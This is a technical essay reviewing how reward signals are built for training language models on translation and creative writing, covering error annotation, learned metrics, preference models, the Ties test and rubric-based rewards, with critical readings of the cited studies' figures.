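The reworded version came last in the official ranking, where the raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and third when professionals marked errors. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. They add that marking errors helps protect free translations, since raters have to point to the wrong words. That seems plausible, but professionals who only gave scores from 0 to 6 also ranked the reworded version third, so most of the improvement seems to come from the raters' expertise.

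The Chinese results were similar. Error marking ranked both human translations above all the machine translations, with average penalties of 3.43 and 3.62, against 5.03 for the best machine translation. WMT had scored one of the two human translations and ranked it below all eight machine translations. Freitag and colleagues treat the expert marks as the standard, so disagreement with them doesn't by itself prove the WMT crowd raters wrong. The systems are from 2020, so the gap between people and machines is out of date. The study is still good evidence that untrained raters can undervalue a correct translation because it is worded unusually.

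### Training a metric to predict the marks

Freitag and colleagues cite an estimate of about one dollar per segment for three annotators. If a policy writes eight outputs for each of 5,000 prompts, marking them would cost about $40,000, and the next round of training would produce 40,000 more to mark. Developers therefore train metrics to predict the scores people would give.

CometKiwi, the small metric from 2022 that could sometimes pick better translations than GPT-4o, works this way. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, join the source and the translation into one text and feed it to a language model trained on many languages. The model turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small network turns these into a single score, ŷ. If y is the human score, training reduces the error

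½ (y − ŷ)²

Some versions also learn to label each word of the translation as "OK" or "BAD". Rei and colleagues first trained the metric on 657,000 human-scored translations in 24 language pairs, with references included. They then continued training without references, on more human scores and MQM annotations. The finished metric needs only the source and the translation. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with human scores in the 2022 WMT competition, well above its rivals' but still far from a perfect correlation of 1.

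Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, use the same principle with a larger model of 12 billion parameters. A label in the input determines whether the model predicts an MQM or an ESA score. They also add artificial bad translations to the training data, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because human annotators rarely see these.

The same model can score with or without a reference, so Juraska and colleagues could measure how much a reference helps. They checked how often the metric agreed with annotators on which of two translations of a segment was better, or whether the two were equally good. From English into German, it agreed on 55.5% of pairs with a reference and 54.8% without. From Japanese into Chinese, the figures were 57.7% and 56.7%, and from English into Spanish the reference made no real difference. A metric trained on enough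 error marks can apparently do almost as well without an expert's translation to compare against.

However, with a predicted score, faultless versions are no longer guaranteed to tie. Suppose a metric gives the two correct Friday translations −1.2 and −1.6 only because its training data contained more sentences like the first. If these are the only outputs in the group, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, however small the gap, because it divides by the standard deviation. A developer could avoid this by treating small differences as ties, but would have to choose a threshold.

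### Language models as annotators

A prompted language model can also produce the marks themselves, which at least lets someone check them. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, gave GPT-4 the source, the translation, a list of error categories and the same three worked examples for every language pair. The resulting scores ranked 96.5% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as human annotators, compared with 95.2% for the best trained metric.

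An earlier version of the prompt also listed mistakes in local conventions, such as the format of currencies. With that version, the model flagged "Euros" in "Admission to the monument is 16.50 Euros", a correct translation from Czech. With the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, this category made up 32% of all the errors marked. When Kocmi and Federmann removed it, about half of those marks moved to other categories and the rest disappeared. A longer list of possible errors can evidently lead a model to mark errors that aren't there.

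In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) prompted small open models to return the faulty spans in a translation, a correction for each, a corrected translation and a score from 0 to 100 in one step. The best of these models reached 0.83 on a measure of agreement with human rankings of translation systems, where 1 is perfect. The reference-free version of MetricX-25 reached 0.71 and CometKiwi 0.60. Agreement between two human annotators was only 0.71.

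The results for individual translations were much worse, with the small models matching human scores less well than the trained metrics did. The small models' marks rarely covered the same words as the annotators' marks, with an overlap of about 10% at best (measured as F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms). The larger Gemini 3 Flash reached about 18%, and pairs of human annotators reached 30% to 37%. On translations from Czech into German, a simple filter removed half of one small model's marks because they were duplicates or referred to words that weren't in the translation.

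As with BLEU, accuracy in comparing whole systems is therefore weak evidence that a grader is ready to reward individual outputs.

### Learning from editors' changes

A short story has no source to check it against, but an editor can still point to a cliché or a clumsy sentence. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on this kind of judgement. They used 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers edited, with about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one example, the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

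The best version of the reward model is a small language model trained on 1,000 of these pairs to tell which of two paragraphs was the edited one and to predict the score of a single paragraph. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it on 4,729 choices between two pieces of writing. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50. For comparison, it includes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text.

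| Choice between | Edit-trained model | o3 | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published author's paragraph and an AI imitation | 99.8 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Very short stories, by people and AI | 80.6 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| AI drafts and their edited versions | 72.6 | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| A published author's paragraph and a student's imitation | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| Chatbot answers that the public voted on | 51.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 |
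| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

The average makes the edit-trained model look better at judging good writing than it is. It gets almost every choice right in the first row, but so does the AI detector, which doesn't measure quality. The edit-trained model does no better than o3 when people wrote both paragraphs. Its clearest real advantage is in the third row, which resembles its training data. That may be enough for a reward model, which has to compare outputs of the same AI.

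Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the reward model on new drafts. For each of 100 drafts, a language model wrote 20 edited versions, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edit and the chosen edit, without being told to look for errors. The chosen edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. In one draft, "an embrace that spoke volumes" became "Finally, we embraced", and the paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 6.8.

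Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores differed by more than one point. When the gap was half a point or less, they agreed only 55% of the time, so small differences in the reward mean very little. The experiment used the reward only to select among finished edits, so it doesn't show what would happen to a policy trained on that reward for thousands of steps.

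### When a bold choice counts as a mistake

A translator may deliberately replace an idiom with a new image, and the result can look like a mistranslation. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, cites evidence that judges may penalize creative solutions in literary translation, and that reference-free metrics prefer literal versions of idioms. If a grader consistently favors literal translations over creative ones, training will make the policy more literal.

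Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, report a suspicious result from their error marker, a prompted language model. It gave human corrections of machine translations an average rank of 1.3, but translations people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Two language pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, had both kinds, and in each the corrected version ranked first and the one written from scratch ranked fifteenth. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the error marker may rank translations higher when they stay close to the source, as corrected machine output tends to. Kim and colleagues had no human scores to settle the question.

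Defenders of error annotation can reply that this is a misuse of the method. Freitag and colleagues' translators could log a choice they disliked as neutral, without penalty, and were told not to mark wording that might seem questionable on its own but worked in the document. Every level of Kim and colleagues' scale carries a penalty. The lowest deducts one point for a slight change of wording that affects neither clarity nor intent. A policy could therefore lose reward for a difference that the grader classified as harmless.

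Specifying what a translation is for also helps, because it can settle whether "My teacher is nice" omits something important. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), experts marked errors in translations for 33 companies with the intended purpose in mind. The companies' official translations did worst, mainly because of their style, and language models given the specifications did better. But even with the purpose specified, the same evaluator sometimes marked an expression as wrong in one translation and let it pass in another.

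### When a faultless version is flat

Error marking is worse at distinguishing excellent outputs from acceptable ones. A prose version of a poem can keep every image and contain no awkward phrases, yet have none of the poem's force. It would get the same score as an excellent version that also has no errors. According to *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers still prefer human translations of literature even though the AI versions are acceptable.

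A judge can mark some of this difference as errors. If a poem depends on its rhymes or a joke on its pun, a translation that loses them has left something out. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) shows that error marks can reflect more than accuracy. Professionals marked errors in over a million words of literary translation and also gave overall scores from 0 to 100. The revision method that reduced the error penalties most also raised the overall scores most, and the most reliable gains were in fluency and style.

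The judge still has to notice what is missing. In *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash often wrongly identified wordplay in literal French translations of English puns, and their quality ratings did not distinguish good human translations from literal ones. A grader built on either model would probably give a translation that loses the joke about the same score as one that keeps it.

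ESA offers another solution, because the overall score doesn't have to follow from the errors annotators mark. Its tutorial includes a stilted German translation of a sentence about people who stayed outside overnight without feeling cold. Annotators are required to mark no errors in it but still score it about 70.

Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their edits: a model trained only on corrected AI paragraphs isn't fully able to reward better human writing. For a later experiment, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each with a score of 7.5. The retrained model gave other paragraphs by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while paragraphs that language models wrote from short prompts got medians between 4.8 and 6.6. However, the researchers chose both the scores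 of 10 and 7.5 and the authors to include.

Both remedies can distinguish a well-written version from a dull one, but they no longer guarantee that versions without errors get the same score. If annotators can deduct 30 points without naming an error, one who prefers the active voice can rate "They postponed the meeting to Friday" above "The meeting was put off until Friday".

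## Learning a score from people's comparisons

Learning from comparisons uses people's preferences as its data. Judges see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the one they like better, without having to identify a fault or give a reason. Their choices can reflect preferences such as a fondness for the active voice, which would be a nuisance in error annotation.

Learning from comparisons suits work whose quality is hard to define. Few readers could write down what makes a short story good, but most can say which of two stories they would rather have read. Padmakumar and colleagues note that choosing between two outputs also takes far less effort than setting out an ideal one. Judges don't need a common scale. One judge's 70 out of 100 may mean the same as another's 85, but "A is better than B" means the same from both. With enough comparisons, differences in taste should also cancel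 out, such as one judge's fondness for the active voice and another's for the passive.

### From choices to scores

A policy in training needs a score for each output, not a verdict on a pair. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every output has a score r, and that the chance of a judge choosing output A over output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

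If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring output's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs r. For each pair in the data, training reduces

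loss = ln(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen output scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen output scores 2 points lower. Training therefore adjusts the model most on pairs that it ranks in the wrong order.

Usually only one judge compares each pair. The loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs' scores widens, so only the other pairs in the data limit the gap. If judges compare thousands of similar pairs and choose the version in the active voice 60% of the time, the reward model minimizes its loss by consistently scoring the active version slightly higher. Quirks that vary from judge to judge mostly cancel out, but a quirk that most judges share ends up in the score.

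### Two ways to split 60 to 40

Suppose 100 judges compare A and B, and 60 choose A. If d is the gap r_A − r_B, the average loss is

0.6 × ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 0.4 × ln(1 + exp(d))

This is smallest when the predicted chance of choosing A is exactly 60%, which gives

d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

Judges may be nearly indifferent between two outputs, or they may form two groups with opposite preferences. With the two correct Friday translations, each judge might see almost no difference and pick the first one 60% of the time. With two essays on "The Road Not Taken", 60 judges might always choose the essay that reads the poem as praise for going one's own way, and 40 might always choose the one that reads it as ironic. Both cases produce 60 choices for one output and 40 for the other, so the loss and the score gap of 0.41 are the same.

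The score doesn't reflect how strongly each judge feels. Suppose the 60 judges who prefer the popular essay would give it 8 out of 10 and the other essay 7, while the remaining 40 would give them 2 and 9. The popular essay averages 5.6 and the other 7.8, yet the comparisons put the popular essay first. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this happens whenever judges differ in ways the reward model has no information about. Bradley-Terry training then amounts to a Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival, however narrow the preference.

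Annotators often disagree. Wang and colleagues report that annotators of a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some reward models, including theirs, predict a distribution of scores for each output, so they can represent two opposing opinions separately.

### A margin for disagreement

In December 2024, Padmakumar and colleagues made an early attempt to measure and reduce the problem. They expected reward models to fail when a prompt has several right answers and when the two outputs are paraphrases. In their examples, a standard reward model gives "Fall" an 85% chance of beating "Summer" as the best season, and "Paris is the capital" a 71% chance of beating "The capital is Paris".

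Their results support only the first half of this claim. The model's predictions matched people's estimates less well on prompts with several right answers, and the difference was even clearer on data sources that the model hadn't trained on. There the correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.69 for prompts with one right answer, although the 0.69 is based on just 10 pairs. The correlation was about the same for paraphrases (0.63) as for clearly different outputs (0.64), and the predictions were slightly closer to people's estimates on paraphrases, with an average error of 18 percentage points against 24. With only 26 paraphrase pairs, the study gives no real evidence that paraphrases are a special problem, although the abstract presents both situations as failures.

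The proposed remedy is a margin in the training loss. For each training pair, Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model give ten separate verdicts, as a stand-in for ten judges. The margin m is the distance of the vote from an even split, so that 10 to 0 gives 1, 6 to 4 gives 0.2 and 5 to 5 gives 0. The loss becomes

loss = ln(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen + m))

The gap between the two scores must now be wider by m to give the same loss as before. This pushes the scores further apart on pairs where the simulated judges agree, so the scores on contested pairs are closer together by comparison.

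On prompts with several right answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and on prompts with one right answer it stayed at 0.80. The gain was larger on unfamiliar data (from 0.38 to 0.49), but results got slightly worse on two of the four familiar datasets. These are modest improvements on a small test. The method also assumes that variation in one model's answers reflects disagreement among people, and Padmakumar and colleagues admit that support for this is mixed. It also can't distinguish people who are indifferent from people split into two camps, since a vote of 6 to 4 gives a margin of 0.2 in both cases.

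### The Ties test

The request to name a colour of the rainbow comes from Ties, a set of 102 prompts that Malik and colleagues wrote by hand with some help from AI. A reward model's score on Ties has two parts. The first, which has a weight of 0.6 according to *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures whether the model ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The second, with a weight of 0.4, measures whether it rates the right answers closer to each other than to the wrong ones.

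Viswanathan and colleagues also show how a reward model can fail on a question of this kind, "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The table gives scores from Skywork, a leading open reward model.

| Answer | Won in 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
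| Jack Sock | Nothing | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | Nothing | −21.9 |

The model fails the first part because Farah, a right answer, scores below Sock. Even without Farah, it would fail the second, because Cabal scores only 3.4 points above Sock but 14.1 below Djokovic. Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, yet their scores differ by 6.5, so people's expectation of a singles champion can't explain all the gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 18-point gap between Djokovic and Farah implies odds of about 66 million to one that judges would choose Djokovic.

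A reward model can still do well on the Ties score with large gaps between right answers if the wrong ones are far enough below. Right answers with scores of 10 and 0 would pass if every wrong answer scored below −10. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure directly how often a reward model gives equally good answers equal scores. For the Wimbledon question, they counted gaps of up to 3 points as ties. Skywork separated the better answer from the worse one in 83% of pairs that differed in quality, but gave equal scores in only 25% of pairs that were equally good.

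Their remedy is to run the reward model many times with random parts of the network switched off. The variation between runs shows how precise a score is, and answers whose scores are too close to distinguish get the same reward. Developers therefore don't have to guess a threshold for ties. Giving these answers the same reward matters because GRPO can turn even a tiny gap into a full-sized advantage. On the Ties prompts, the method brought the scores of equally good answers closer together for all the reward models tried, but made the models slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

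Newer graders do better on Ties, but less reliably than on the rest of the benchmark. The next table combines results from Malik and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and *BiArbiter* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Skywork-Reward-V2* introduced a newer family of reward models, and *BiArbiter* trained a small grader for several kinds of decision. The overall score is an average that includes Ties.

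| Grader | Overall | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 61.3 | 34.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best version (8 billion) | 86.5 | 83.9 |
| LMUnit, 70 billion | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Malik and colleagues' best model (70 billion) | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 75.4 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| BiArbiter, 4 billion (November 2026) | 71.9 | 78.8 |

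The best model overall isn't the best on Ties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores much higher than GPT-4o overall but much lower on Ties. Training can also lower a model's Ties score without much effect on its overall score. The final version of BiArbiter scored 8.4 points lower on Ties than the model it started from, but its overall score fell by less than a point because its scores on safety, staying on topic and mathematics rose. Written criteria seem to help. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), they raised one prompted model's Ties score from 57 to 82.

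Many researchers never see such changes because they leave out Ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) both drop it because its scoring doesn't fit their set-up of one right answer and three wrong ones. *IdeaReward* (2026), on grading research ideas, treats fewer tied scores as better and finds that judges limited to whole-number ratings often tie in more than 40% to 60% of cases. Frequent ties are a problem if one idea is better than the other, but they are correct for equally good answers such as "red" and "green".

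*UNMASK* (2026) searched automatically for shortcuts and found that length still helps to predict which answers in the Ties test are right, so a grader could gain some points just by favouring answers of a certain length. The test's prompts also have short, factual answers, so a good score shows that a grader can treat "red" and "green" alike, but not that it can do the same for two good stories.

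### Stories and upvotes

Nobody can draw up a list of equally good stories, so researchers need some record of what readers preferred. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. Votes also depend on how long a story has been online, among other things, so the researchers kept a pair of stories only if both had at least 10 votes, the totals differed by at least 25%, and the story with more votes was posted later. The longer story still won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

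The filtering made a large difference. A small reward model trained on a much bigger set without the rule about posting dates never got past 65% on the test. With that rule but without balancing lengths, it reached 70%, and it usually scored the longer story higher.

The best Bradley-Terry model, with 8 billion parameters, matched the votes in 78% of the test pairs. A prompted model of the same family and size matched 58%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted model in the study, matched 73%. Reddit readers' taste is evidently regular enough for a small model to learn from their choices alone.

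Fein and colleagues then tested whether the scores also matched people's preferences among new stories written by AI. For each of 40 prompts, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers from the US and Britain compared each pair. They chose the higher-scored story 57% of the time and the lower-scored one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices matched the workers' choices no better than chance.

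This result is weak support for Fein and colleagues' conclusion that the reward model works on new material, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a 57 to 41 split implies a score gap of only ln(57/41), or about 0.33, which is less than the gap for 60 to 40. The experiment can't establish why the gap is so small. Perhaps the 64 stories were too alike for anyone to have a firm preference. The crowd workers may also have had different tastes from Reddit's voters, or the reward model may have learned signs of quality in amateur writing that mean little in AI prose.

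Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the stories voters preferred often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. Many of the losing stories were dry or confusing, but grammatical errors didn't generally set them apart. A policy trained on these scores would probably learn to end its stories with a twist. The forum's readers may want that, but a quiet story with no punchline could be just as good and would tend to lose. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also upvote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

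### When neither text has an error

Most reward models learn from general comparisons, in which the rejected output often contains a mistake, so they might be good at finding errors but poor at judging style. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs from 51 kinds of writing, including poems, speeches and product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. The benchmark includes only pairs whose scores differed by at least one point and that did not differ greatly in length.

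On these pairs, four reward models that output a single score were right 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Fourteen prompted language models averaged 53.9%. The table compares the single-score models with three reward models from the RM-R1 family, which write out their reasoning before they choose.

| Grader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward models (average of four) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
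| RM-R1, from a 7-billion DeepSeek model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1, from a 14-billion DeepSeek model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, from a 7-billion Qwen2.5 model | 81.8 | 73.3 |

Explicit reasoning may help a grader judge creative quality, but the starting model and the training data seem to matter at least as much. Ying and colleagues conclude that such judgments may require reasoning. The 81.8% their abstract reports for reasoning graders is the best model's score in English. The average of the six reasoning results is 64.6%, and two graders of the same family and size differ by 25 points in English. Among the prompted models, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, got 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, got 68.7%. In LitBench, training a grader to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy from about 78% to 72%.

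A grader's correct choice doesn't show that its reasoning was sound. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a grader with only two possible verdicts can easily reach the right one through an unreliable critique, and that training on the verdict alone then reinforces that critique.

The low average for single-score models also needs some caution. One of the four, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics. Its English results match another model's to the decimal in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. But leaving out both models' English results raises the average only to 54.7%, so the main finding still holds. Ying and colleagues also emphasize that the same model can do well in one genre and terribly in another, such as 61.5% on Chinese role-playing and 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Getting 2 of 11 choices right would give 18.2%, so some of these swings may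 come from very small samples.

It is less clear how well the annotators' choices represent good writing in general. Ying and colleagues required at least two of three annotators to prefer the same text. Two will always agree unless someone scores the texts as equal, so the set may include many pairs on which the third annotator disagreed. Only four people annotated the English texts, so a grader that fails to predict their choices may reflect different taste rather than worse taste. The choices can't be mostly noise, though, because one grader predicted more than four-fifths of the English ones. That grader may have learned something about style, or it may have relied on a simpler cue such as length, which varied about three times as much among the chosen English texts as among the rejected ones.

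The two studies of creative writing are compatible. Fein and colleagues' reward model learned the taste of one large group of readers from tens of thousands of their choices. The single-score models in Ying and colleagues' test had learned from other comparisons, which were almost no help in predicting four annotators' views on style. Adding more general comparisons may not help much, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites a finding that reward models improve with more data on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. A developer who wants a grader for fiction probably needs choices made by the intended readers. Upvotes are easier to collect, but they can replace those choices only if the voters resemble the intended readers.

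## Grading by written criteria

A reward model trained on comparisons gives scores without reasons. If it scores a quiet story below one with a twist, the score doesn't show whether the quiet story was badly written or the people who made the comparisons just prefer twists. With a rubric, anyone who disputes a score can find the criterion responsible and change it.

Rubrics also suit tasks with several correct outputs, because a criterion can specify what any good answer must do without specifying how. The criterion "Gives the right day for the meeting" fits both "The meeting was put off until Friday" and "They postponed the meeting to Friday", but excludes an answer that says Monday. A rubric can also include merits, such as an ending that earlier scenes have prepared, which are hard to capture in a list of errors. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds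 that rubrics help even when an answer key exists, since checking only the final answer ignores the quality of the reasoning.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions. A language model writes a separate rubric for each question, usually while looking at a reference answer. The average rubric has seven or eight criteria, each labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). A pitfall is a mistake to avoid, worded so that avoiding it earns the points. A second language model, the grader, then decides whether the output meets each criterion, and

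reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose the task is to write a short story in which someone returns a borrowed object. The first story is a comedy in which a man returns a ladder after eleven years, and his neighbour climbs to her attic and finds everything she ever borrowed from him. In the second, a widow takes back her sister's coat after a long silence, and the sister asks her in. In the third, a student returns a bicycle, thanks the owner and walks home.

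| Criterion | Weight | Ladder | Coat | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone returns a borrowed object | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| The return changes something between the two people | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| The story avoids stock phrases | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Early details prepare the ending | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| The title adds something to the story | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

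The ladder and coat stories have almost nothing in common, but GRPO gives both an advantage of +0.7, and the bicycle story −1.4. These advantages depend on the choice of criteria. If the rubric also had "The ending surprises the reader" as an important criterion, the rewards would be 1.00, 0.85 and 0.63, and the advantages +1.1, +0.1 and −1.3. The policy would then learn to write twists, because the new criterion prescribes one way for a story to be good. Even the original rubric gives a competent story and a brilliant one the same reward if both meet all five criteria.

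The grader can also read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, though nobody can trace the score to particular criteria. They used this version for the comparison below, on 1,000 clinical conversations from HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
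| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4 |
| Reward: grader's score, no reference or rubric | 23.9 |
| Reward: grader's score, with a reference | 31.7 |
| Reward: rubric by a model without a reference | 32.0 |
| Reward: rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
| Reward: rubric by a model with a reference | 35.9 |

Training with rubrics worked much better than training with bare scores, but not always better than grading against a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats grading against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. The test also somewhat favours rubric training because it uses rubrics for grading. On multiple-choice science questions, training with rubrics beat training with bare scores by a smaller margin, up to 7% in relative terms.

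The exact weights seem to matter little. In a separate set of runs, the full rubrics scored 37.2%, the same rubrics without importance labels 38.8%, and rubrics with only the essential criteria 34.9%. Using the same general criteria for every question, such as "response is concise", did worse than writing a rubric for each question.

### How one expert's choices return

A rubric based on a reference answer can turn the choices of whoever wrote that answer into requirements. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents with a standard formula, then recommends starting with about 150 to be safe. It doesn't explain why 150 rather than another cautious amount.

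Even so, one of the rubric's two essential criteria requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq. An answer that did the same calculation, gave the same warning and chose a different cautious dose would miss 1.0 of the 5.3 points and get a reward of 0.81. GRPO would then push the policy towards the reference's dose. Similarly, a rubric based on the ladder story could require a comic tone, and the coat story would lose points for being sad.

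Basing the rubric on several answers should help, since a feature found in only one of them is less likely to look essential. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the language model that writes the rubric four answers of different quality and ask it for criteria "applicable to alternative valid answers". Their main contribution, however, is a different way to apply the criteria.

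### Comparing outputs on each criterion

A yes-or-no check can't rank two outputs that both meet a criterion. In MatrixReward, the policy generates eight outputs for a prompt, and the grader compares every pair on each of three to five criteria, with ties allowed. An output's win rate on a criterion is its wins plus half its ties, divided by seven, the number of other outputs.

The method gives a criterion more weight if its scores vary widely across the outputs, and less if it ranks them much as other criteria do. For example, if "clear" and "easy to follow" produce the same ranking, both get less weight, so the policy doesn't earn the same credit twice. Shen and colleagues combine these weights with importance ratings from the model that wrote the rubric.

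The best results in the group on each criterion together define an imaginary ideal output, and the worst results define its opposite. If D⁺ is an output's distance from the ideal and D⁻ its distance from the opposite,

reward = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

If two criteria count equally and the group's win rates range from 0 to 1 on both, an output with win rates of 0.7 and 0.7 gets a reward of 0.70, leaving aside a scaling step. An output with 1 and 0.4 gets 0.64, although its average is also 0.7. Among strong outputs, the formula gives a higher reward for being good on every criterion than for excelling overall with one weak spot, which may be right for a medical answer but is debatable for a poem.

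Shen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 2,560 prompts. It averaged 63.0 on four tests of open-ended answers, compared with 61.8 for the best rival method, which also compares outputs, and 56.1 for the best standard method that scores each output separately. Replacing the distances with a weighted average of the same win rates lowered the result to 59.8. On the one test devoted to writing, the model beat the best separate-scoring method by only 2 points (63.7 against 61.6), though the grader had to make 112 judgements per prompt instead of 8. The same language model graded the training and the tests, so the trained model may partly have learned the grader's preferences.

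Comparing outputs is a disadvantage when a task has several correct ones, because the grader may rank one above another. The ladder and coat stories both pass the check on early details, but a grader asked which story prepares its ending better will probably pick one. MatrixReward then gives more weight to the criteria that separate the outputs, even if all of them are good. It keeps valid outputs equal only if the grader declares ties.

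### How much of a preference criteria can capture

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's preferences written criteria can predict. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people received them, such as upvotes for stories, acceptance of scientific papers and prizes for jokes. From these they made 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, code, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

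Each task has three predictors. The first uses only programs, which can check, for example, whether a code change passes its tests. The second adds written criteria, which a language model applies to each text. For stories, one of the most useful criteria was "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds". The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and the recorded preferences, with the criteria scores also available to it.

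The measure of accuracy is AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random preferred text above a random other one (0.5 is guessing). The share of the predictable preference that programs and criteria capture together is

share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5)

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, the forum that also supplied LitBench's stories, the criteria score 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives a share of 0.165/0.292, or 57%. The table gives averages for the 19 tasks that Spangher and colleagues analysed most closely.

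| Field | Tasks | Captured by programs and criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3 | 60.8 |
| Creative writing | 2 | 61.4 |
| Humour | 3 | 84.7 |
| Code | 4 | 86.1 |
| Public comments on US regulations | 2 | 86.5 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 87.9 |
| Press releases | 1 | 89.1 |

The paper's introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review, as fields where criteria capture only 61% to 85% of the preference, but then calls humour highly articulable. The two descriptions are consistent, because humour is at the top of that range and much closer to code than to fiction. Humour is unusual because programs alone capture only about 30% of the preference. A language model with a criterion about misdirection can often recognize a good punchline, which a program can't do.

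The low figure for creative writing may reflect what makes a story popular online more than its literary quality. It averages two measures of popularity, upvotes and the number of followers on the web-fiction site RoyalRoad. According to an appendix, the grader applied the criteria poorly to the RoyalRoad texts, so the gap there reflects the grader's limits. For stories that experts chose for best-of lists, the criteria captured everything the trained model did. Across all fields, the gap was largest for community votes and smallest for experts' selections.

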